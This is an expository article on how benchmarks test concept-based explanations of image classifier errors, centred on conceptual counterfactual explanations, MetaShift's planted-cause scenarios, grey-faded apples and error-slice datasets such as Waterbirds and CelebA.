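# Natural and clinical image benchmarks for concept-based explanations of classifier mistakes

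## What a concept-based explanation of a mistake claims

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, usually with a probability. Today it is nearly always a neural network. A concept-based explanation gives the reason for one of the classifier's mistakes using properties a person can name, such as snow, stripes, blur or an X-ray taken from the side. Many older methods instead mark the pixels that most affected the output, and the viewer has to guess why those pixels mattered. To test whether a concept-based explanation gives the real reason for a mistake, researchers need pictures for which they already know the reason, and there are only a few ways to get them.

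Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, start with a photograph of a zebra that a network labels "African hunting dog". Their method gives each concept on a prepared list a positive or negative score. Stripes get a large positive score, while polka dots and "dogness" get negative ones. These scores mean that the network would have answered "zebra" if the image had more stripes or looked less spotted and dog-like. The slides for their talk show another zebra, which a network labels "African crocodile" with a probability of 78%. There the scores are +0.43 for field and −0.79 for water, so the explanation attributes the mistake to the surroundings rather than the animal.

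Both explanations sound reasonable, which is part of the difficulty. What they assert depends on how the method arrives at the scores.

### A direction for each concept

A network processes a picture in layers, each of which represents the picture as a list of numbers called an embedding. Abid and colleagues use the second-to-last layer of ResNet18, a common and fairly small network, where the embedding has 512 entries. The encoder, which is everything before that layer, turns pixels into the embedding, and the head, which is everything after it, turns the embedding into class scores.

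None of the 512 numbers need correspond to anything a person would recognise, but combinations of them sometimes do. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to find the combination for a chosen concept with little computation. The method takes pictures that show the concept, such as striped things, and pictures that don't, and runs both sets through the network to get their embeddings. It then fits a linear classifier, which is a flat boundary that separates the striped pictures from the rest. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. Moving an embedding along the CAV raises the linear classifier's score for "striped". The embedding's signed distance from the boundary, its margin, serves as a measure of how much of the concept the picture has.

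As Kim and colleagues point out, even a randomly chosen set of images yields a CAV, though a meaningless one. They therefore refit the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and discard the concept unless its effect on the class is consistent. They used CAVs to study whole classes, measuring, for example, the fraction of zebra pictures for which a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. That fraction describes the network's behaviour across the class, so it doesn't explain an error on one picture.

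CAVs remain in use. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) generates counterfactual chest X-rays by adding a CAV to an embedding or subtracting it, then decoding the result into an image.

For everyday photographs, Abid and colleagues assembled a concept bank, a fixed list of 170 concepts from which the explanation has to choose. It holds objects (mirror, person), settings (street, snow), textures (stripes, metal) and image qualities (blurriness, greenness). They fitted each CAV with a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, on 100 pictures with the concept and 100 without unless they state otherwise, and measured its accuracy on pictures held back from the fitting. They dropped concepts with an accuracy below 0.7, which removed only mouse (0.68) and awning (0.66) and left 168. Accuracies for the remaining concepts range from 0.70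 for flag and bag to 1.00 for polka dots, with snow at 0.84 and stripes at 0.91.

### From a mistake to a ranked list

Conceptual counterfactual explanation (CCE), the method behind the zebra scores, takes a misclassified image, its correct label and the concept bank, and searches for a small change in concepts that would correct the prediction. It requires access to the network's internals but not its training data.

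The search starts by putting the concepts on a common scale. For each one, CCE takes the largest margin among the pictures used to learn the concept and stretches the CAV to that length. One unit of redness then means the greatest amount of redness seen in those pictures. Write $b(x)$ for the embedding of picture $x$, $t$ for the head, $y$ for the correct label and $\tilde{C}$ for the stretched CAVs stacked in a table. CCE looks for a list of weights $w$, one per concept, that minimises

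$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(y,\; t(b(x) + w\tilde{C})\big) + \alpha\,|w|_1 + \beta\,|w|_2 .$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which falls as the probability of the correct label rises. The other two terms penalize large weights. The $|w|_1$ penalty (the sum of the absolute weights, with $\alpha = 0.1$ by default) tends to push most weights to exactly zero, so the explanation involves a few concepts rather than all 168. The $|w|_2$ penalty has a much smaller factor, $\beta = 0.01$.

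Without limits, this search could "explain" a mistake by adding grass to a picture already full of grass, so Abid and colleagues put bounds on each concept's weight. If the concept's linear classifier detects the concept in the picture, the weight cannot go above zero. If the concept is absent, the weight can rise only until the margin reaches the largest one seen in the concept's pictures. Similar bounds apply to removal. The weight cannot go below zero if the concept is absent, and if it is present, the weight can fall only until the margin reaches the lowest one seen. After each step of the search, the algorithm moves any weight outside its bounds to the nearest permitted value. Once the weights settle, it ranks the concepts by weight. The whole process takes under 0.3 seconds per picture on an ordinary processor.

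A made-up case with an embedding of two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, shows the parts at work. Let the score for "dog" before conversion to a probability (the logit) be

$$2h_1 + 0.5h_2 - 1 .$$

Snow lies along $h_1$ and grass along $h_2$. Both concepts have a maximum margin of 1.5 and a boundary through zero. A photograph of a dog has the embedding $(-0.2,\ 0.4)$. Its logit is $-0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -1.2$, which gives a dog probability of 0.23, so the classifier misclassifies the photograph.

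Adding a full unit of snow raises $h_1$ by 1.5 and therefore the logit by 3, which brings the probability to 0.86. A full unit of grass raises the logit by only 0.75, for a probability of 0.39. Testing the concepts one at a time would still put grass on the list. But grass has a margin of 0.4, which is above zero, so it is already present in the image and its weight cannot be positive. Snow has a margin of −0.2 and is absent, so its weight can go up to $(1.5 + 0.2)/1.5 \approx 1.13$. With the default penalties, the search reaches this maximum, where the dog probability is 0.90, and returns snow alone. The resulting explanation is that the classifier missed this dog because there was no snow.

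The bounds are only as reliable as the linear classifiers behind them. The snow classifier has an accuracy of 0.84, so it misclassifies about one in six held-out images. Whenever it detects snow in an image that has none, the bound rules out the correct explanation.

A more basic worry is that CAVs overlap. Kim and colleagues note that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that are far from perpendicular. Suppose the bank in the toy case also contains "mountain", with the same maximum margin and boundary. Suppose too that its CAV points 0.8 along $h_1$ and −0.6 along $h_2$ because the mountain pictures happened to be snowy and bare. Adding a full unit of mountain then raises the dog probability to 0.68. In the joint search, mountain ranks second, with a weight of about 0.35, though nobody built a preference for mountains into this classifier. *Concept Bottleneck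 Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) argues more generally that even a combination of numbers that predicts a concept well doesn't show how to change that concept *alone*.

A positive score for stripes means that the embedding has too little of the stripes direction, but the photograph may still show stripes clearly. CCE will propose more stripes whether the encoder failed to register them or the encoder registered them and the head gave them too little weight. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, tried to distinguish these two errors by translating a ResNet18's embeddings into those of CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. They attributed a mistake to the encoder if CLIP also mislabelled the translated embedding. By that test, about 40% of the misclassifications were encoder errors and about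 60% were head errors. The split depends on the quality of the translation, but it suggests that neither kind is rare.

Still, editing embeddings in this way does change the predictions of real networks. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) shows a street scene that a network correctly labels "driveway" with 69% confidence. Removing one concept from the embedding did not change the label. Adding another then changed it to "apartment building" at 22%, and a different pair of edits changed it to "runway" at 57%.

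A newer variant only removes concepts. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal from the embedding changes the prediction, and the smallest sets that preserve the prediction when all other concepts are removed. They criticize earlier methods for either establishing no causal link between concept and prediction or handling only one concept at a time. This criticism only partly applies to CCE, which changes the embedding and weighs many concepts together. But CCE doesn't guarantee that its list of concepts is the smallest, or the only one, that would work.

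### Setting a concept by hand, and describing a group of errors

The tests also include two other forms of explanation. One requires a different kind of classifier, called a concept bottleneck model (CBM), which first predicts a set of named concepts from the picture and then predicts the class using only those concepts. Koh and colleagues built a CBM for knee X-rays that estimates ten properties radiologists use, including bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and computes the severity of arthritis from them. A second CBM identifies bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour.

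Because the model predicts only from the named concepts, a user can change one and see how the prediction changes. If a radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she sets that value to "none" and the model recomputes the grade. If the new grade is right, the wrongly predicted bone spur explains the mistake. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

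The intervention changes a value inside the model, so it doesn't show what would happen if the patient's knee were different. In the paper's example, swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, but correcting the model's estimate of swelling can still make its arthritis grade more accurate.

A slot named after a concept also does not always represent that concept. One of their models, trained with much more emphasis on the grade than on the concepts, got slightly worse when they gave it the true concept values. Later work describes a related problem called leakage, in which the concept values carry information about the class beyond what the concepts mean. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) also uses intervention to check for this. Accuracy rose steadily as more groups of concepts were corrected, which the paper takes as a sign of little leakage.

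The other form describes an error slice rather than a single image. An error slice is a set of images that share a property and on which the model errs unusually often. The standard example comes from chest X-rays. A drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so drains and collapsed lungs occur together in hospital data, and a classifier can learn to look for the drain. It then misses patients with a collapsed lung who don't have a drain yet. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) sets two requirements for a slice. The model must do worse on it than elsewhere by a set amount, which was ten points of accuracy in the paper's experiments with trained models. The images must also be coherent, meaning that a person who knows the field would recognise what they have in common, because a random collection of errors would meet the first requirement but be useless.

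Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, put the condition in a short formula for a class $y$ and an attribute:

$$e(S_{y,\,\text{attr}}) \gg e(S_{y,\,\neg\text{attr}}),$$

where $e$ is the error rate. Comparing within one class matters here. Otherwise a property that merely marks a difficult class would look like the source of the difficulty.

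A slice also needs a name. Domino places images and phrases in a shared embedding and looks for phrases that fit the slice. Liu and colleagues search the radiologists' reports for words that appear more often for images in the slice than for correctly classified images of the same class, and find words such as "tube" and "lateral". In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a vision-language model, a system that takes pictures and answers in text, receives a collage of each cluster and describes it in five words, most important first. None of these methods edits an embedding or a concept, so a slice description is evidence only that errors and a property occur together. Showing that the property causes the errors takes further evidence.

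### Association, cause and a plausible story

"The classifier missed this dog because there was no snow" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Blaming snow for a missed dog can mean that the classifier has learned an association between dogs and snow. This claim is about the network as a whole, and one can check it without any explanation method by comparing accuracy on dogs with and without snow. Blaming snow can also mean that the association caused *this* mistake. The toy classifier shows why this second claim needs more evidence. Its formula weights snow four times as heavily as grass, so the association is there. But in a dog photograph with the embedding $(0.4,\ -0.7)$, snow is present and grass is not. The dog probability is 0.37, and adding a full unit of grass raises it to 0.55. The missing grass explains this mistake better than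 the snow does, even though the classifier relies mostly on snow.

Correcting a mistake with an edit doesn't establish what caused it either. *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of networks that detect deepfakes, corrected 99.8% of the misclassified samples by adding or removing concepts in the embedding. The paper treats this as a sign that its concepts capture what the network uses, which seems fair for the concepts taken together. But if nearly every error can be corrected by some edit, the success of a particular edit is weak evidence that it reversed what had gone wrong.

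The remaining meaning is that the explanation makes sense to the reader. African hunting dogs have blotched coats, so it is easy to believe that a network mistook a zebra for one because the zebra looked "too spotted, too little striped". This would be just as easy to believe if the network had actually reacted to the colour of the soil.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. These are the usual terms, and they apply to image classifiers as well as the language systems the paper discusses. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant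 will reoffend, along with an explanation that she believes gives the model's real reasons.

They say people's judgements of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also rule out scoring explanations by how well users perform with them. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust it, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system decides.

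CCE runs the classifier's real head on the edited embedding, so adding the vector does produce the reported prediction. It is less certain that the vector is named correctly, or that the edit reflects how the original error arose. Other concept methods also have problems with faithfulness. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) write in *FaCT* that concept explanations fitted to an already trained network are not always faithful to it, and Bhusal, Rampazzi and Clifford (2025) find the same problem in *FACE* for many methods that extract concepts automatically. Both papers propose a remedy, so they have some interest in showing that the problem exists. In tests for *ConceptSMILE* (2026), an auditing method, faithfulness varied between concepts within the same system, which argues against certifying a method once and trusting it from then on.

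Nobody can check an explanation directly against a network's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states that faithfulness can only be measured indirectly, that each measure relies on its own assumptions, and that the results can vary with the task and the model.

### Where the right answer comes from

Scoring an explanation requires a ground truth to compare it with, and experimenters have three sources for one. Abid and colleagues use all three in a single paper.

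Experimenters can plant the cause of a mistake in the training data. Abid and colleagues trained classifiers on animal photographs in which, for instance, every dog appeared with snow, and then checked whether CCE identified snow when the classifier missed a dog without it. They also trained a control model on the same kinds of animals in mixed surroundings. I think this method mostly respects Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against answers supplied by people, because the answer "snow" records what the experimenters did to the training data, not what anyone believes the network ought to do. The planted skew makes it very likely that the network learned the association, but it doesn't establish that the association caused a particular mistake. Abid and colleagues claim in the published abstract that CCE "accurately identifies the spurious correlation as the cause of model mistakes", which needs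 more support for any single picture. The skew is the likely cause if the control model classifies the same snowless dog correctly, but if the control model misses it too, the dog may just be hard to see.

Experimenters can also leave the training data unchanged and infer the likely cause of a mistake from the records. In one of the medical tests, a network that learned to detect collapsed lungs only from frontal chest X-rays had to judge images taken from the side. The records establish that the training data had this gap, but they don't prove that the gap caused the mistake on a given image. That inference is strong when the network has never seen a side view, and weaker when the records show only that some group of patients is scarce.

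An expert can also judge the explanations. A dermatologist reviewed CCE's explanations for misclassified skin photographs, such as blur or too much hair, and confirmed them as "plausible reasons why these images may have been difficult to classify". This shows only that the explanations are plausible, because a dermatologist knows what makes a photograph hard for dermatologists, and the network may have misclassified it for a different reason.

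## Photographs with a planted cause

To plant a cause without altering any pictures, experimenters need a large stock of photographs whose surroundings are already labelled. They can pick the training pictures so that, for instance, every dog stands in snow. Abid and colleagues used a collection published as MetaShift, which they call MetaDataset in their paper and MetaShift in their slides.

### Where the labels come from

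In *MetaShift*, Liang and Zou (2022) regrouped an existing collection of about 113,000 photographs, each of which comes with a list of the objects in it. To make the set "dog with frisbee", they gathered every dog picture whose list includes a frisbee. They dropped sets that were too small (fewer than 25 pictures, for example). The result is 12,868 sets across 410 classes, averaging 31 sets per class and 200 pictures per set. Most of the contexts are accompanying objects, like the frisbee, but 37 describe the general setting, such as indoors, ocean or rainy weather, and 114 describe properties such as colour or material.

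The object lists originally come from *Visual Genome* (2016). More than 33,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, described the pictures and verified the descriptions. They wrote in free text, so one worker might write "sofa" and another "couch" for the same object. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) merged these words into a fixed vocabulary, removed links that looked wrong between objects, and added labels for location and weather. Liang and Zou started from this cleaned version.

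So a snow label usually means that somebody noticed snow and wrote it down. A missing label is weaker evidence, because people don't list everything they see, and a dog without a "grass" label may well be standing on a lawn. Some labels are also wrong. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations, excludes MetaShift because a manual check of its cat and dog pictures found many errors, including pictures that lacked the animal, the accompanying object or both. The paper gives no error rate. Other papers still use MetaShift. For example, *$A^2$* (2026) builds an eight-class animal test from it, in which the training and test pictures of a class share no context labels.

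An animal's surroundings can strongly affect how a classifier labels it. Liang and Zou trained networks on 400 pictures to tell cats from dogs, then tested them on 129 pictures of dogs with shelves. The cats in the training pictures always appeared with sofas or beds. A network with standard training got 84% of the test dogs right when the training dogs appeared with cabinets and beds, but only 24% when they appeared with boats and surfboards, labeling the rest as cats.

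The difficulty for anyone who wants to plant a single cause is that choosing pictures by one label also selects whatever tends to accompany it. Liang and Zou measure this with the overlap between two sets of pictures $X$ and $Y$ of the same animal:

$$\text{overlap}(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|,|Y|)} .$$

Suppose 60 dog pictures have the label "snow", 40 have "mountain" and 30 have both. The overlap is 30/40, or 0.75, and if a classifier learns dogs from the 60 snow pictures, half of them also show a mountain. The experimenters will count "snow" as the right answer, but the classifier may also have learned to use mountains, or pale backgrounds, which have no label.

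### The twenty scenarios

Abid and colleagues built 20 training sets and trained one classifier on each to recognise five animals: cat, dog, bear, bird and elephant. In each training set, one animal appears only with a chosen concept. In the dog(snow) scenario, for example, all the training dogs are in snow. The planted concept appears with dogs in nine scenarios, cats in seven, birds in two, and bears and elephants in one each.

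Abid and colleagues start from a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and retrain only its last layer on 750 pictures. All 20 classifiers reached an accuracy of at least 0.7 on validation pictures, and all did worse on the affected animal when the planted concept was absent. For each scenario, they then take 50 pictures of that animal that lack the planted concept and that the classifier gets wrong. CCE ranks the concepts in the bank for each picture. Precision@3 is the share of pictures for which the planted concept ranks in the top three.

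They also report the median rank of the planted concept in each scenario. The table gives the averages over all 20.

| Method | Precision@3 | Median rank of the planted concept |
|---|---|---|
| CCE | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| CCE, one concept at a time | 0.91 | 2.00 |
| CoCoX | 0.73 | 4.63 |
| CCE on the control model | 0.04 | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 0.02 | 82.65 |
| Conceptual sensitivity | 0.003 | 76.5 |

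CCE scores lower when only the top one or two concepts count instead of the top three, which Abid and colleagues attribute mostly to concepts that occur together. In dog(snow), for example, the top two are sometimes "muzzle" and "dog". These answers are correct but unhelpful, since a missed dog would be easier to recognise if there were more dog in the picture. A user who gets "muzzle, dog, snow" still has to work out that snow is the informative concept.

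The one-at-a-time version adds a full unit of each concept separately, without CCE's bounds, and ranks the concepts by how much the probability of the correct animal rises. Its average is only slightly lower than CCE's, and most of the gap comes from one scenario, dog(chair), where CCE scores 0.98 and the simpler version 0.36. Over the other 19 scenarios, CCE averages 0.943 and the simpler version 0.936. CCE does better in six of the 20 scenarios, worse in seven and equally well in seven. This test therefore gives little reason to prefer the joint search. That isn't too surprising, because the test pictures lack the planted concept by design, and the bounds are meant to stop CCE from adding concepts already present.

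CoCoX is an earlier method by Akula and colleagues that also looks for concepts to add or remove. Abid and colleagues wrote the version that scored 0.73, because the original code repository did not contain the algorithm and the original paper did not give its settings. They replaced a search over whole numbers with a continuous one and used a different solver. They also let the method choose from the entire bank, whereas the original considers only concepts selected in advance for the predicted class and the correct class. The original might have scored higher or lower than 0.73.

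Conceptual sensitivity, from Kim and colleagues' work on CAVs, measures how the class score responds to a tiny step along a CAV. Its Precision@3 of 0.003 is worse than chance, so it is an easy baseline to beat. The low score is surprising because the last layer is linear, so a tiny step and a long one push the class scores in the same direction. One remaining difference is that both versions of CCE use the stretched CAVs, which may affect the ranking a lot. Abid and colleagues say only that the measure was meant for whole classes rather than single pictures.

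The averages also hide some variation between scenarios:

| Scenario | CCE | One concept at a time | Control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog(snow) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| dog(chair) | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0 |
| dog(sand) | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0 |
| dog(grass) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0 |
| cat(cabinet) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| dog(horse) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| bird(water) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

CCE scores above 0.9 in 16 of the 20 scenarios and does worst on dog(grass) and dog(sand). Missing labels may partly explain the grass result. A dog picture with unlabelled grass can end up among the test pictures, and CCE's bounds then prevent it from adding grass because the grass is already there. The score of 0.94 for cat(grass) would fit this explanation, because the cats in MetaShift tend to be indoors and the dogs outdoors, so unlabelled grass should be rarer in the cat pictures. Alternatively, closely related concepts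 such as "field" may take the place of grass in the top three.

### Why the control model matters most

Comparing CCE with random choice shows only whether it does better than luck. A method could easily do so without detecting anything the experimenters planted, for instance by naming whatever usually surrounds dogs. Abid and colleagues checked for this by running CCE with the same test pictures on the control model, which had learned the same animals in mixed surroundings.

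Only the last layer was retrained, so both classifiers turn a given picture into the same embedding, and the same CAVs and bounds apply to both. If CCE identifies snow as a cause with one classifier but not with the other, the difference must come from the last layer's weights, which differ because of the training pictures. In dog(snow), CCE identifies snow for every mistake of the planted model and for none of the same pictures with the control.

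The control also shows that the concepts used for planting tend to rank in the top fifth of the bank even when nothing has been planted. Their median rank in the control is about 32, against about 83 for random choice, so a comparison with random choice alone would not account for this advantage.

In a few scenarios, CCE often selects the planted concept even with the control model. It selects water for 66% of the bird pictures and horse for 50% of the dog pictures. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, separates correlations that exist in the world from those that a skewed choice of pictures creates, and its standard example of the first kind is waterbirds on water. A control trained on ordinary bird pictures would therefore learn some of that link anyway. The horse result is harder to explain, though the CAV for "horse" may partly capture what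 horses and dogs have in common. In both cases the planted model's near-perfect score overstates the effect of the planting, which raised the score by 30 points in bird(water) and 50 points in dog(horse).

The control's average Precision@3 is 0.04 in the main results but 0.067 when calculated from the 20 values in the appendix, of which 17 are zero and the others are 0.18, 0.50 and 0.66. Abid and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but it is small compared with CCE's score of 0.95.

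A bigger problem is that the control may classify many of the test pictures correctly. CCE would then have almost nothing to correct, its penalties would keep the weights near zero, and the planted concept could miss the top three for that reason alone. The paper doesn't report how many of the 50 pictures the control misclassifies. A stricter comparison would use only pictures that both models get wrong. Another would run the same misclassified dog picture through the dog(snow) and dog(bed) models and check whether CCE's explanation changes from snow to bed.

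The retraining of a single layer also affects how much evidence 50 pictures provide. Write $h$ for the embedding of a picture, $v_{\text{dog}}$ and $v_{\text{cat}}$ for the last layer's weights for the two animals, and $\tilde{c}$ for the stretched CAV of snow. If CCE adds $w$ units of snow, the lead of "dog" over "cat" changes by

$$w\,(v_{\text{dog}} - v_{\text{cat}}) \cdot \tilde{c} .$$

The embedding $h$ doesn't appear in this formula, so a unit of snow raises "dog" relative to "cat" by the same amount in every picture. The rankings can still differ between pictures, because the bounds differ and because one dog may be mistaken for a cat and another for a bear. But the 50 pictures are closer to one test repeated many times than to 50 independent tests. The results are consistent with this, since seven of CCE's 20 scores are exactly 1 and 17 of the control's are exactly 0. It seems safer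 to count the test as 20 trials than as 1,000.

This setup also favors CCE, because the classifier can learn about snow only by giving more weight to directions already in the embedding, and CCE searches those same directions. If Abid and colleagues had retrained the whole network, the encoder could have changed too, and the planted association might have been harder to express as a CAV.

### Partial, missing and double plants

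In the main test, every training picture of the affected animal shows the planted concept, which rarely happens in real data. Abid and colleagues therefore gradually lowered the share of these pictures that show it. When the share was about 20% or higher, CCE identified the planted concept in a majority of the scenarios. They also tried a batch version, which looks for one set of weights that corrects a group of mistakes on average, and report that it too ranks the planted concept among the main causes.

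As the share of training dogs in snow falls, it becomes less certain that snow is the right explanation for a mistake. If only a fifth of the dogs are in snow, the classifier has trained on plenty of dogs without it, and many of its mistakes on snowless dogs probably have other causes. The scoring still counts "snow" as the correct answer for all of them. A hit in this variant is decent evidence that CCE can detect a weak association, but much poorer evidence that it has explained the individual mistake.

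They also removed the planted concept from the bank to see what CCE would offer instead. For dog(bed), the top five are sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard, which would lead most people to think of a bed. Abid and colleagues say that the concepts hint at the missing one in almost all scenarios. Some of the hints are faint:

| Scenario | Top five without the planted concept |
|---|---|
| dog(bed) | sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
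| dog(snow) | mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| dog(sand) | water, airplane, horse, blueness, mountain |
| elephant(building) | horse, cow, pedestal, car, bucket |
| bear(chair) | food, candlestick, plate, lamp, fabric |

A reader who knows that the planted cause is "chair" can see a dining room in the last row, but one who doesn't might conclude that the classifier has a problem with food. The dog(sand) case is worse because "water" is a believable answer but a wrong one. This variant has no score, and the people who judge the results know what was planted, so it mostly measures plausibility. It also shows that CCE gives no warning when the real cause isn't on its list.

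In another variant, the affected animal has two planted concepts; for example, 50 of the training dogs appear with water and 50 with a bed. The one-at-a-time version attributes every misclassified dog shown to both a lack of water and a lack of a bed, including one dog already in water and one already on a bed. CCE's bounds rank the concept that is already present lower. These are selected examples without a hit rate, but they do show the bounds working as intended, which the 20 scenarios could hardly show.

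### Deleting the planted concept

Researchers have also used MetaShift to check whether a planted concept caused a classifier's mistakes, by deleting the concept from the classifier and seeing whether the mistakes go away. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) does this with a type of CBM built on top of a trained network. In one of its ten scenarios, every training picture of a table also contains a dog, but no test picture of a table does. The edit sets the weight from the concept "dog" to the class "table" to zero. Across the ten scenarios, such edits improved accuracy by almost half as much as retraining the model on pictures like the test ones.

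Removing the planted associations made the models more accurate, which is fairly direct evidence that they caused some of the errors. But the experimenters have to know which concept to delete, so this experiment doesn't test whether a method can find the cause.

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) repeated the experiment. In one case, a linear CBM had learned beds from pictures that mostly included cats, and the test pictures showed beds with dogs. After the "cat" concept was deleted, the model did not recognise a single bed. The paper concludes that the model had relied entirely on the shortcut. That explanation must be incomplete, because a concept that measured only cats should have contributed little to pictures of beds with dogs. The "cat" value probably also reflected something else, perhaps fur or bedclothes.

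CAVs have the same weakness. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that the linear classifiers behind them often separate a concept's pictures accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. A CAV for white, open landscapes can therefore pass the accuracy threshold for CCE's bank as a CAV for snow. If the dogs in the training pictures also stood in white, open landscapes, CCE would score a hit on "snow" with either CAV.

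### Apples turned grey

A dog in snow and a dog on a carpet differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why a classifier missed the second one. Abid and colleagues avoid this problem in a smaller test by changing the picture rather than the training data. They use SqueezeNet, another small network trained on ImageNet, whose pictures of Granny Smith apples (a green variety) are all in colour. They blend a correctly classified picture, step by step, with a grey copy of itself. The probability of "Granny Smith" falls as the green fades, and in one example the network eventually predicts "mortar" instead. Over the same steps, CCE's score for "greenness" rises.

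They repeated this with 25 apples. The average greenness score rose as the pictures lost their colour, although a few apples didn't follow the trend. They also removed the red from a picture of a robin and one of a strawberry until the network got them wrong, and CCE ranked "redness" as the most important concept for correcting both.

The colour change almost certainly caused these mistakes, because the network had recognised the same apple before and nothing else was different. None of the 20 scenarios offers such strong evidence about an individual picture.

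Part of the rise in the score is built into CCE, however, because its bounds rule out adding greenness until the linear classifier stops detecting green. From then on, the weight can go up to

$$\frac{d^{\max} - d}{d^{\max}},$$

where $d$ is the picture's margin for greenness and $d^{\max}$ is the concept's maximum margin. With a $d^{\max}$ of 1.5, the limit is 0 at a margin of 0.6, 1.2 at a margin of −0.3, and 1.4 at a margin of −0.6. Fading the green out of any picture, whatever it shows, gives greenness more room to rise. CCE will use that room only if adding green also helps to restore the correct label, so the result isn't automatic. It would be more convincing alongside a comparison in which the network misses the apple for some other reason, such as heavy blur, while the experimenters fade the colour by the same steps. If greenness rose just as much there, the score would be following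 the colour of the picture and not the cause of the mistake.

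## Benchmarks that score groups of errors

The grey apples give strong evidence about single pictures, but only because the experimenters caused each mistake themselves. When a mistake turns up in ordinary testing, usually nobody can be sure what caused it, and the picture may just have fallen on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Many benchmarks therefore test whether a method can find an error slice, a group of pictures on which the classifier often fails. For example, experimenters can count how often a classifier fails on land birds over water, and if the dataset records which pictures those are, they can check any group that a method proposes against them. Slices are also more useful to developers, who can collect more pictures of a neglected group or give it more weight in training.

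The drawback is that a list of pictures can be entirely right and still leave open why the classifier fails on them.

### Four datasets and their presumed slices

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses four datasets that show the range of these tests.

Waterbirds consists of images of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto a forest, a bamboo forest, a lake or an ocean. The classifier has to tell land birds from water birds, and about 95% of the birds in the training set have the matching background. The presumed slices are land birds on water and water birds on land.

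CelebA holds about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "blond hair". Konforti and colleagues train classifiers to predict the sex label and name men with blond hair and women with heavy makeup as the slices. Their version of MetaShift has mostly indoor cats and outdoor dogs, so the presumed slices are outdoor cats and indoor dogs.

Each picture in MNIST-Sum shows two handwritten digits from 0 to 3 side by side, and the correct answer is their sum. In the dataset, 90% of the (1,1) pairs are coloured red, and there are only a tenth as many (2,2) pairs as usual. The slices are the (1,1) pairs that aren't red and all the (2,2) pairs.

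The table gives the accuracy of one kind of classifier, a CBM whose concept and class predictors learn together ("jointly trained").

| Slice | Share of its class in training | Accuracy on the slice | Accuracy on the rest of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on water | 5.0% | 80.6% | 99.7% |
| Water birds on land | 5.0% | 63.6% | 94.7% |
| Blond men | 2.0% | 69.8% | 97.0% |
| Women without lipstick | not given | 70.7% | 98.2% |
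| Outdoor cats | 16.8% | 38.0% | 96.0% |
| Indoor dogs | 16.8% | 42.0% | 94.8% |
| (1,1) without red | 3.3% | 0% | 98.5% |
| (2,2) | 4.8% | 0% | 97.2% |

The fourth row doesn't match the benchmark's description. The paper's text names women with heavy makeup, but its accuracy figures divide women by lipstick, and the classifier does badly on those without it. The two labels are separate in CelebA but must overlap considerably, so the women misclassified as men probably wear little makeup. It is unclear which group the published scores refer to.

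A presumed slice is also not necessarily a weakness of every classifier. An ordinary network trained on the same CelebA pictures classified 95.6% of the blond men correctly, compared with 98.9% of the other men. That gap of about three points is smaller than the ten-point drop that Domino's tests require of a trained model. The benchmark still scores methods on whether they find blond men among this network's results.

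### What the scores count

Suppose a method divides the Waterbirds pictures into several slices. Slice A is the best match for land birds on water, because 8 of its 10 most typical pictures belong to that group. Slice B is the best match for water birds on land, with 6 of 10. Precision@10 is the average of the two shares, (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7.

Slice purity uses the same matches but counts every picture in the slice. If 24 of the 40 pictures in A are land birds on water, and 9 of the 30 in B are water birds on land, the purity is (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45. Konforti and colleagues call this measure matched ground-truth group frequency.

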